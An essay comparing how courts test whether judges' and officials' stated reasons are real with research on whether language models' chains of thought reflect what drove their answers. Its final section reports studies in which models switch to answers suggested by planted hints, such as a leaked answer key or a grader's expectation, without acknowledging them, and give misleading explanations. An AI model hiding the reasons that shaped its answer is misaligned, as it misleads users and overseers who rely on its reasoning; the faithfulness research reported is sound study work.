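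An agency with a well-written rationalization could pass both tests, and one nearly did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The documents showed that he had begun pursuing the question soon after taking office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department did so only after he had approached the Attorney General. Five justices concluded that the stated reason was "contrived" and sent the decision back. The government then dropped the question.

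Chief Justice Roberts's opinion accepted that an official may arrive already favouring a policy, and that a court may not reject his stated reason merely because he also had unstated ones. The Court rejected Ross's explanation because the evidence showed almost no connection between it and what he had done, but it did not say what his real reason was. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation, and he predicted a flood of similar challenges.

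### Counterfactuals and inconsistencies

The procedures ask different questions and use different evidence to answer them.

| Case | Question for the court | How the court answers it |
|---|---|---|
| *McDonnell Douglas*, *Reeves* | Did discrimination determine the outcome? | Mostly by inference from unequal treatment or a false reason |
| *Mt. Healthy* | Would the decider have done the same without the improper reason? | By an explicit counterfactual |
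| *Batson*, *Miller-El*, *Flowers* | Was race a substantial part of the motive? | By inference from unequal treatment and false statements |
| *Chenery* | Do the agency's own grounds support its decision? | By reading the explanation, without testing the motive |
| *Department of Commerce* | Does the explanation fit what the agency did? | By inference from conflicting documents |

Courts ask the counterfactual question directly only under *Mt. Healthy*. Employees in employment cases must ultimately show that the decision would have been different, but juries usually have to infer this from inconsistencies. The great advantage of inconsistencies is that courts can observe them, but they are better evidence of carelessness than of motive. A prosecutor who strikes every juror with a relative in prison, black or white, will pass the court's test even if he chose that rule because it removes more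 black jurors. An honest prosecutor who misremembers a juror's answers may seem to have discriminated.

### Why judges are largely exempt

Courts rarely apply these tests to one another. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the Supreme Court refused to accept a trial judge's testimony, given six years after his decision, about what he had considered in reaching it. Appeal courts do examine a judge's stated reasons, but they generally ask whether the result was right in law, and they may uphold it on a ground the judge never mentioned. *Chenery* contrasts this practice with the stricter rule for agencies. In the deposit dispute, a court hearing the landlord's appeal could decide that the missing inventory was irrelevant and still rule against him because he missed the deadline, so he would never learn whether the inventory had mattered to the adjudicator.

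The exemption has limits. Prosecutors can charge a judge with taking bribes, and in *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997) the Supreme Court let a prisoner seek evidence that a corrupt judge had treated him harshly to draw attention away from the cases in which the judge took money. A judge must also step aside when the risk of bias is too great. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the Court disqualified a judge from hearing an appeal by a company whose chief executive had spent about $3 million helping to elect him. Even then, the Court considered how great the risk of bias was for an average judge in that position and did not decide whether this judge was actually biased.

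Defenders of the exemption point out that almost every trial has a loser who would like to question the judge, and that no judgment would be final if losers could do so. Judges on a panel would stop telling one another their doubts if a lawyer might later read them aloud. Someone would also have to assess the judge's answers, presumably another judge, whose own reasons would be open to the same challenge. The answers might also be unreliable, because a judge's memory of her first impression of a case may have shifted towards her final view.

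These arguments are good ones against questioning judges under oath, but much weaker against comparing their decisions. In Flowers's case, the evidence of the prosecutor's motives came from transcripts and lists of jurors, and judges leave a far fuller public record than prosecutors do. Critics can also reply that an appeal is no substitute, since it tests whether the reasons justify the result, not whether they produced it. The argument from finality still has some force, because a losing party who searched a judge's past rulings would nearly always find some that looked inconsistent. Courts could address that problem by requiring a strong pattern before considering a challenge.

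Courts mostly don't let litigants use a judge's pattern of rulings to challenge her stated reasons. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court said that a judge's rulings alone are almost never valid grounds for disqualifying her for bias. Suppose an adjudicator of deposit disputes excused 20 polite landlords who had no inventory but ruled against 20 rude ones, each time "because there was no inventory". If a prosecutor struck black jurors for a reason that applied equally to white jurors he kept, a court would make him explain the difference.

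## What tests on judges have found

Litigants can rarely test a judge's stated reasons, but researchers can if judges volunteer to decide invented cases. The researchers randomly vary an irrelevant detail between judges. If the detail changes how often one side wins and no judge mentions it, some of the judges left out a reason that affected their decision. Other researchers study real decisions, where they can't control the details but have hundreds of thousands of opinions to work with.

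### One appeal, two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal. They adapted it from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s. Each judge had both sides' briefs, a list of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision, and had to uphold or reverse the conviction and write a short explanation. Posner and Saran (2025) repeated this design with the language model GPT-4o in *Judge AI*.

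The defendant, a general, had supplied an allied army in Bosnia with ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The only dispute in the briefs was whether the law requires the help to be "specifically directed" at the crime. The prosecution conceded that the general's help was not.

The researchers varied the defendant and the precedent that judges received. Some judges received *Vasiljević*, which had described aiding and abetting as specifically directed help, but only in passing while defining something else. Others received *Šainović*, which had rejected the specific-direction requirement, but in a case about an officer who helped soldiers of his own army. Each precedent favoured one side, but a judge could respectably decline to follow it.

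The defendant was either Horvat or Vuković. Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Vuković, a Serb, chaired a nationalist party and had told the trial court that his only regret was that "too few of Serbia's enemies died". Neither man's character affects what "aiding and abetting" means. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction, counted from the decisions in the study's *Online Appendix*.

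| | *Vasiljević* (favours the defendant) | *Šainović* (favours the prosecution) | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction about 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. The precedent had no detectable effect, and the small difference observed was in the opposite direction from the one the precedent supported. Spamann had asked law professors to predict the results, and they expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

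This was not apparent from the judges' explanations. Twenty judges discussed the precedent, and half of them followed it. None gave the defendant's nationality, politics or attitude as a reason, though one judge who upheld Horvat's conviction came close by dismissing "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

The judges treated the precedents much as Llewellyn's paired canons would lead us to expect. Among those who upheld Vuković's conviction, all five who discussed *Šainović* followed it. All four who discussed *Vasiljević* declined to follow it, giving reasons such as that the defence had quoted it out of context. Three judges who reversed Horvat's conviction discussed *Šainović* and did not follow it. One of them pointed out that the officer in that case had commanded the guilty unit and had been at the scene. Each argument is respectable, and a reader who saw only one opinion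 would have no reason to be suspicious.

The experiment therefore suggests that the judges' decisions depended little on a reason many of them stated and heavily on one that none of them stated. Many judges also relied on the wording of the statute, or argued that requiring specific direction would protect senior officers who keep their distance from the killing. The experiment can't show whether these reasons influenced anyone, because every judge had the same statute and much the same policy arguments.

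### How much 32 judges can show

With so few judges, both results are imprecise. The plausible range for the gap between the defendants is roughly 16 to 75 points. The range for the precedent's effect includes 30 points in the expected direction, which would be large by most standards, so the failure to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none.

Three judges also seem to have entered the wrong verdict, since they recorded a reversal but wrote reasons for upholding the conviction. Correcting all three would narrow the gap between the defendants to 40 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2 per cent of the time. The prosecution brief in the *Šainović* version also mistakenly said that the decision "required" specific direction, instead of "rejected", although the quotation that followed made the true position clear. The researchers concluded from the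 judges' written reasons that none of them was misled.

A harder problem is that the two defendants differed in nationality, politics, remorse and the towns where the crimes took place, so we can't tell which of these differences moved the judges. The judges may also have considered some of them relevant. The parties had agreed that only the legal definition was in dispute, but a few judges wrote about the general's intent anyway. A judge who thought intent mattered could have taken Vuković's remark about dead enemies as evidence of it. That would be a legal mistake, but a different one from convicting a defendant for being hateful.

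*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a larger sample of 299 judges from seven countries, including the Americans from the first study. Outside the United States, the researchers added a much stronger precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's actual decision to acquit the general on whom the case was based.

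In this larger group the gap between the defendants was only nine percentage points, and chance would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. The nine-point figure includes the American judges and a Chinese group with a gap of 23 points, so the gap in the other five countries was probably smaller. The first study seems to have measured the effect at its largest. Precedent had no clearer effect, though. Judges with the strong precedent for acquittal upheld the conviction six points less often than judges with the precedent against acquittal, a difference that could also be due to chance.

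Spamann and colleagues conclude that precedent matters, at most, not much more than sympathy. Their upper estimate still allows for a large effect, an odds ratio of 4, which is the difference between upholding 50 and 80 per cent of convictions. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the strong precedent made a difference of 11 points, about twice the overall figure. If that difference is real, citing a precedent is weak evidence of having relied on it, but it too could be due to chance.

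Other experiments have produced conflicting results about sympathy. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie tested whether sympathy for litigants affects judges' rulings on points of law. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the researchers describe asking judges to decide whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. More judges found the policy unconstitutional when the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would cover all inmates. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), however, Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the result. They had registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

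It is fair to conclude that legally irrelevant facts about a party can influence judges without appearing in their reasons. The 45-point figure makes the frequency and size of this effect seem far more certain than they are.

### Legal reasons left out, and legal reasons put in

A judge can also conceal a sound legal reason. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of officially selected cases, and most Chinese judges have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal part in their work. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges. Of the 38 given one of the weak precedents, 32 upheld the conviction, compared with four of the ten given the strong precedent for acquittal.

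Yet only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and the effect was about as large among those who didn't. The judges also spent more than three times as long reading the precedent as reading the statute, according to the computers' logs. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, contrasts this with the other countries, describing judges as paying lip service to precedent where they are supposed to follow it and taking it into account where the rules forbid it. Ten judges are too few to settle how strong the Chinese effect is. If it is real, the judges may have left out the precedent simply because Chinese judgments don't mention precedents.

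A judge who has been swayed by an improper influence needs some other reason to put in writing. In experiments on serving Chinese judges, reported in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence verdicts, then looked at how the judges justified the results. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the outcome and adjusted whether a law applied. They also found or denied that one thing had caused another, or that someone could have foreseen the result, and they drew different conclusions from the same facts.

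An adjudicator in the deposit dispute could do all of this if the landlord's letter had turned her against him. She could classify the stain as ordinary wear rather than damage, decide that the rule allowing deductions doesn't cover carpets this old, doubt that anything the tenant did caused the mark, or simply find the tenant more believable. Adjudicators also take each of these steps in honest decisions, so the landlord can't detect a rationalization by looking for suspicious kinds of argument. Liu and Li detected a pattern by comparing judges who had seen the improper factor with judges who had not.

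Their experiments leave open whether the judges knew what they were doing. If Simon is right about coherence-based reasoning, a judge who starts to favour one side will sincerely come to see the causal question that way too. (Liu has also tested, in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, whether making judges write their reasons before they decide weakens such influences.)

### Ideology in real cases

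Volunteers in an experiment know that nobody will go to prison. Research on real cases avoids this weakness. The best-known research of this kind concerns the US Supreme Court. In 1993 the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth set out the attitudinal model, in which justices vote by comparing the facts of a case with their own ideological attitudes and values. Justices are unusually free to vote this way because they hold office for life, choose most of their cases and have no court above them. The model is supported by a 1989 study in which Segal and Albert Cover scored each nominee's ideology from newspaper editorials written before confirmation. The scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the justices' later votes in civil-liberties cases.

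That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't show that the reasons in the justices' opinions were idle. Imagine two deposit adjudicators, one who leans towards tenants and one who leans towards landlords, with these invented rates of wins for the tenant:

| | Tenant-leaning adjudicator | Landlord-leaning adjudicator |
|---|---|---|
| No inventory | 90% | 60% |
| Inventory supplied | 50% | 20% |

The adjudicators' differing leanings make a difference of 30 points whether or not there is an inventory, so a researcher who compared the two adjudicators would find a clear effect of ideology. But the inventory makes a difference of 40 points with either adjudicator. When they write "because there was no inventory", they are often giving a reason that affected the decision. A correlation between ideology and votes can't show this, because the researcher needs to compare how the same adjudicator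 decides with and without an inventory.

Ideology can also affect a verdict by making the stated reason more persuasive to the judge. The first adjudicator may think that landlords should bear the risk of their own poor records, and therefore treat a missing inventory as more serious than her colleague does. A justice's view of how far courts should defer to the police could have the same effect. Ideology probably has more influence in the Supreme Court than in courts that cannot choose their cases, because the Supreme Court decides only a hundred or so cases a year, mostly ones on which good lawyers disagree.

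Lu and Chen (2025), in *Motivated reasoning in the field*, looked for ideology in the reasons judges give. They collected 318,474 opinions published between 1891 and 2013 by US circuit courts, the federal appeal courts just below the Supreme Court. They trained a program to predict whether a judge was on the Republican or Democratic side from an opinion's wording or from the earlier cases it cited. Circuit courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges of both parties see a similar mix. If party made no difference to how judges write, the program should do no better than chance.

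The researchers call the polarization of citations "consistent, albeit modest". The polarization of wording was stronger and increased significantly over the period. Both declined when a panel included judges from both parties and when midterm elections approached, while dissents became more common. But judges in contention for a Supreme Court vacancy became more partisan in the precedents they chose. This suggests that judges adjust their stated reasons to their readers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an opinion simply records how the judge reached the result.

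Lu and Chen define motivated reasoning as the ability to predict a judge's party from the opinion. But predicting a judge's party doesn't establish motivated reasoning, because two judges could sincerely hold different theories of law, follow them wherever they led, and still be easy to tell apart. They could also reach the same verdict in different words, in which case the partisan wording would not be evidence of why either litigant won. The study is good evidence that politics influences how judges explain their verdicts, but much weaker evidence that their explanations are untrue.

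### Judges who resisted a bias

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues, in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). They gave problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 judges and to samples of lawyers, law students and the general public. In one problem, people had left reusable water containers in a desert, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against littering. The containers were for immigrants crossing the border illegally in one version, and for workers building a fence to keep immigrants out in another.

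The members of the public and the law students tended to answer according to their cultural and political values. The judges and lawyers did not, although the judges were divided over issues such as climate change in much the same way as the public. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to professional judgment, the trained habit of noticing the legally relevant features of a case and ignoring the rest.

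The judges' political values didn't affect their reading of a statute, which is strong evidence against the view that judges decide cases by their politics. But the result covers only political influence, and a judge unaffected by politics can still be influenced by dislike of a rude landlord. Horvat and Vuković differed mainly in how likeable they were, and neither belonged to a side in American politics. The two studies are compatible if legal training protects judges better against their politics than against their feelings about the person in front of them.

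That explanation may be too simple, because the studies also disagree about students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 American judges with 91 students from elite law schools on the war-crimes appeal. The students' verdicts depended on the precedent and not on the defendant, the reverse of what it found for the judges. Perhaps students apply a precedent because they have been taught to, while judges have learned how easily they can get around one. Whatever the reason, experiments that use students in place of judges, including those behind the theory of coherence-based reasoning, may overstate or understate the effects they would find in real judges.

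### Ordinary cases and hard ones

Most of these experiments test hard cases, in which two answers are defensible, because a problem with only one would leave nothing to measure. Spamann and colleagues accept that precedent often does decide results, and give the example of *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. Every American court has followed it since, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. *Obergefell* itself cited more than a hundred earlier decisions, none of them directly on point. A judge who now cites *Obergefell* to strike down a ban on same-sex marriage is almost certainly giving the real reason for the decision, but the same can't be assumed of the citations in *Obergefell*.

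Lower courts may follow such a decision partly because they fear reversal. A judge may then cite a reason that actually determines her ruling but that she doesn't believe in, as did the adjudicator who thought the fuss about inventories was foolish.

Real appeals also suggest that hard cases are the minority. Lu and Chen's collection contains 279,167 majority opinions and 26,441 dissents, fewer than one dissent for every ten majority opinions. These figures overstate how often judges agree, because judges sometimes suppress a disagreement to save time or avoid conflict. Their agreement could also come from shared reactions to the facts, as Leiter's realists would expect, rather than from the law.

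Klerman and Spamann's car accident case gives some support to that last possibility. The dispute was an everyday one, and the judges' sympathies had no visible effect, but the evidence that the law mattered was weak at best. According to an earlier version of the paper (2021), many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. They may all have believed that injured people should recover their losses, and comparing judges with one another would not reveal a reason they shared.

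An everyday subject is therefore not enough to make a stated reason trustworthy. The law also has to be clear, and something has to hold the judge to it. This fits Engel's survey, which reports that legal education reduces the effect of stereotypes only when the rules are simple. If an adjudicator rejects a landlord's claim because he missed a fixed deadline, and the panel that reviews her decisions enforces deadlines strictly, her stated reason is very probably the real one. If she rejects it because she found the tenant more credible, or because an earlier decision in the landlord's favour was "distinguishable", he learns how she defends the verdict but may learn little about how she reached it.

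## What tests on language models have found

In most tests on language models, researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, then check whether it does and whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading feature, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted accordingly, and their chains of thought justified the new answers without mentioning the feature. Those models reasoned step by step only when prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the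 hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions, adding hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. The table shows how often the reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint.

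| What the hint claimed | Runs in which the answer switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the file gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

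The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, but individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models acknowledged cheating more often than deferring to someone. This is a problem in disputes, because parties seldom have an answer key but can easily write that a retired judge thinks they are bound to win. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

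Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found for the same model with the same six kinds of hint. Young's hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the two studies scored disclosure differently. We can therefore learn little about a model from its disclosure rate unless we know how the researchers worded the hints and scored the answers.

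### How researchers score disclosure

Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint. A hint counted as influential if the model's answer changed to the one it suggested. The disclosure rate is then

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Both parts of this fraction can be wrong. A model whose answers vary from run to run might have switched without any hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a test on maths problems that a model had got wrong. The researchers suggested the correct answer and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. When they ran the original versions of these problems again with no hint, the model solved 59 per cent of them. Many of the switches that seemed to be caused by the hint could therefore have happened by chance.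 The problem is probably smaller in Young's study, because a model is less likely to land by chance on one particular wrong answer. Still, the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) rightly objects to treating single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness.

Judging whether a model has acknowledged a hint is harder still. A companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applies three scorers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for phrases that signal acknowledgment gives a disclosure rate of 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases where the search finds nothing raises the rate to 82.6 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint gives 69.7 per cent, which Young treats as the primary figure.

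For the Stanford professor, the last two scorers gave 97.3 and 53.9 per cent. The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but it presented the professor's view as a basis for the answer in only about half the cases. In the deposit dispute, a model might write "the tenant's solicitor says the landlord has no case, but I will weigh the evidence myself", and then rule for the tenant because of what the solicitor said. A phrase search counts that as disclosure. The stricter scorer is better for finding the real reason for a verdict, because the model's sentence would leave the landlord worse informed than silence would.

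Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of influenced cases, while the final answer did so in about 28.6 per cent. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint, but the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so a short reply with no explanation would produce the same gap. Either way, a landlord who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

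### What silence about a hint proves

When a model follows a hint without mentioning it, its explanation leaves out a reason that affected its answer. The reasons it does give may still be true.

Suppose the deposit file contains a note that a senior adjudicator would rule for the tenant. The note might lead the model to bring up the missing inventory sooner and write more about it, and that discussion might then lead it to rule for the tenant. Both the note and the missing inventory would then be operative reasons, with the note acting through the inventory. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works this way, as a subtle bias that builds up, mostly unmentioned, as the model reasons. It tests for this by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning to see where the likely answer begins to shift. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*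 (2025) similarly argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

This argument may be too lenient on the model, because the landlord wants to know why he lost, and the note is the part he could have challenged. Still, the argument is right that the hint tests measure omissions. To find out whether the written reasons affected the verdict, researchers have to change the reasons themselves.

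*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted thoughts inside models' reasoning. The planted text often changed the answer, so the reasoning had some influence on it. But when the models explained their answers, they seldom mentioned the planted text. The disclosure rate for blatantly objectionable thoughts was close to zero in most models and 17.9 per cent in Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible ones much more often.

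Models are also less likely to use a hint without mentioning it when using it takes effort. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with complex ones, which a model has to work through to use. All 11 models sometimes followed simple hints without saying so, some about ten times as often as others. With complex hints, models gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint hardly more often than they gave the same answer with no hint, except for one model, where the rate was 17 percentage points higher. This is what we would expect if models have to write down intermediate steps on hard problems, but a model needs no such steps to be put off by a rude letter.

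### Inserted words

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues designed a test that inserts ordinary words into the input instead of artificial hints that give away the answer. A trained program edits the input until the model's answer changes, and the researchers check whether the new explanation reflects the edit. In the deposit file, the program might change "the landlord" to "the elderly landlord". If the verdict changes but the explanation doesn't mention his age, it has left out something that affected the verdict.

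*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a version of this test, adapted to models that process images:

CT = 1 − (1/N) Σ Δᵢ(1 − Mᵢ)

Here N is the number of edits, Δᵢ is 1 if edit i changes the answer and 0 otherwise, and Mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the edit and 0 otherwise. An edit lowers the score only if it changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it. If 20 edits out of 1,000 change the answer and the model mentions none of them, it still scores 0.98. A model can also get a perfect score by repeating the whole file in every explanation.

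Siegel and Heess (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, proposed two changes. They measure how far an edit shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, so an edit that cuts the tenant's chance of winning from 90 to 55 per cent counts even though she still wins. They then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the edit:

CCT = corr(shiftᵢ, Mᵢ)

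A model now scores well only if it mentions influential edits more often than unimportant ones. A later paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), goes back to recording only whether the answer changed, but keeps the correlation. The resulting score, phi-CCT, accounts for most of the variation in the original CCT. The correlation therefore seems to matter more than the probabilities. This is convenient because the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

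The next table applies both scores to invented results for 100 inserted words, 20 of which change the verdict.

| How the model explains | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | CT | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the whole file | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Mentions words at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Selects what mattered | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

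The model that repeats everything gets a higher CT score than the one that distinguishes important words from unimportant ones. The first model can't score well on the correlation, because it mentions every word regardless of importance.

Single words are still a poor stand-in for the considerations that decide a dispute. The correlation that Matton and colleagues calculate uses whole concepts instead, such as a patient's sex or the result of a scan. For each question x, it compares the concepts' causal effects on the answer (CE) with their explanation-implied effects (EE), which are the rates at which explanations of the original and edited questions present them as influences:

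F(x) = corr(CE(x), EE(x))

Suppose the inventory changes the tenant's win rate by 4 points and explanations cite it 95 per cent of the time. The figures are 5 points and 40 per cent for the photographs, 12 points and 20 per cent for the age of the carpet, and 22 points and 0 per cent for the tenant's tone. The correlation is −0.83, so the model tends to cite a concept more often the less it affected the verdict. Because the effects come from changing one concept at a time, a low score may sometimes be due to overdetermination, where the other concepts are enough to produce the same verdict.

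### Explanations that help to predict a model

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted hints are becoming less useful because capable models increasingly ignore them, and they quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the company lacks "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". (Young's hints still changed between 20 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model, so the older tests are not obsolete yet.)

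Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model rules for the tenant "because there was no inventory", a reader should expect it to be kinder to a landlord who has one. They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees or moral dilemmas, and asked each for a yes-or-no decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision in a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases came mostly from real records and differed in at most two features. The researchers express the improvement as a share of the errors that were left to correct:

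NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictors get 70 per cent right without explanations and 80 per cent with them, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 per cent. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Some of the shortfall from 100 per cent came from randomness in the models' answers. Even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of only 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for predictors using its explanations.

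Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families of models, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes produced about nine-tenths of the gain that the models' own explanations did. Most of the useful information was therefore available to an outsider who had seen only the question and the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders could name the same influences as the people they read about. The small remaining difference suggests that models have some knowledge of their own grounds that outsiders lack.

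Some explanations were much worse than average. In the models selected for this analysis, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicts that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

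Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, and most on predicting diabetes, with 42.8 per cent. Mayne and colleagues note that Matton and colleagues also found models less faithful on ethical questions. Disputes between people probably resemble the dilemmas more than they resemble the diabetes records. Misleading explanations did not usually come from hidden prejudice. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation produced more misleading explanations than changes in race or sex, perhaps because the models could not easily describe how they weighed complicated but relevant facts.

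### Swapping the legal authority

Lawyers expect a decision to depend on the authority it cites. Sadhu and colleagues tested whether this holds for seven open-weight models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, small or medium-sized by current standards. They told the models to name the legal test, statute, precedent or clause they relied on, and the models did so in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers.

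The researchers then kept the facts fixed and changed the authority. For instance, a model might read that prison staff had opened a detainee's medical letters, then decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. The verdict changed 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of the time across the human-rights cases and a similar set of US Supreme Court cases, in which the "authority" was only a subject area, such as criminal procedure. When the models decided whether a confidentiality agreement contained a given obligation, swapping the obligation changed 43.3 to 50.0 per cent of verdicts.

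The difference between these two percentages does not measure unfaithfulness. The naming rate is high partly because the prompt required a name and models follow instructions, and "no violation" may be correct under both articles. For better comparisons, the following table shows how often each change to the question altered the verdict for five of the models. The last column uses only cases in which the facts violated exactly one of the two articles.

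| Model | Same article, reworded question | Different article | Placeholder with no legal standing | Different article, correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 40.7% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 43.3% |

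In every model, changing the article had more effect than rewording the question, so the verdicts responded to something about the article. But a model that applied the law correctly would change its verdict in every case in the last column, and these models changed theirs in about half the cases or fewer. Ordinary legal mistakes explain some of this shortfall. Qwen3-8B answered 88.9 per cent of the original questions correctly. If it were equally accurate on both articles and its mistakes were unrelated, its verdict should change in about 80 per cent of cases. It changed in 48.1 per cent, which suggests that the facts often led it to the same verdict whichever article it had named.

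The samples are too small for finer conclusions. Each comparison uses only 30 cases, so the plausible ranges are often more than 30 points wide. After allowing for the number of comparisons, the researchers could reliably distinguish only one pair of models, and only in one of the two sets of rankings. Only 12 of the 30 confidentiality agreement cases had different correct answers. In those 12, the change rate was 50.0 to 66.7 per cent, higher than in the full sample for all six models tested. The problem persisted in a 70-billion-parameter model and in a version of a model trained for legal reasoning.

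The models were least sensitive when the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe". The task was to choose which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, completed an extract from an American judgment, and replacing the name changed only 0 to 21.7 per cent of the models' choices. Low sensitivity may be the right result here, since a precedent binds because of what the earlier court decided. A good lawyer would probably choose the same holding with the name blacked out. A fairer test of reliance on a precedent would change what it decided and keep its name.

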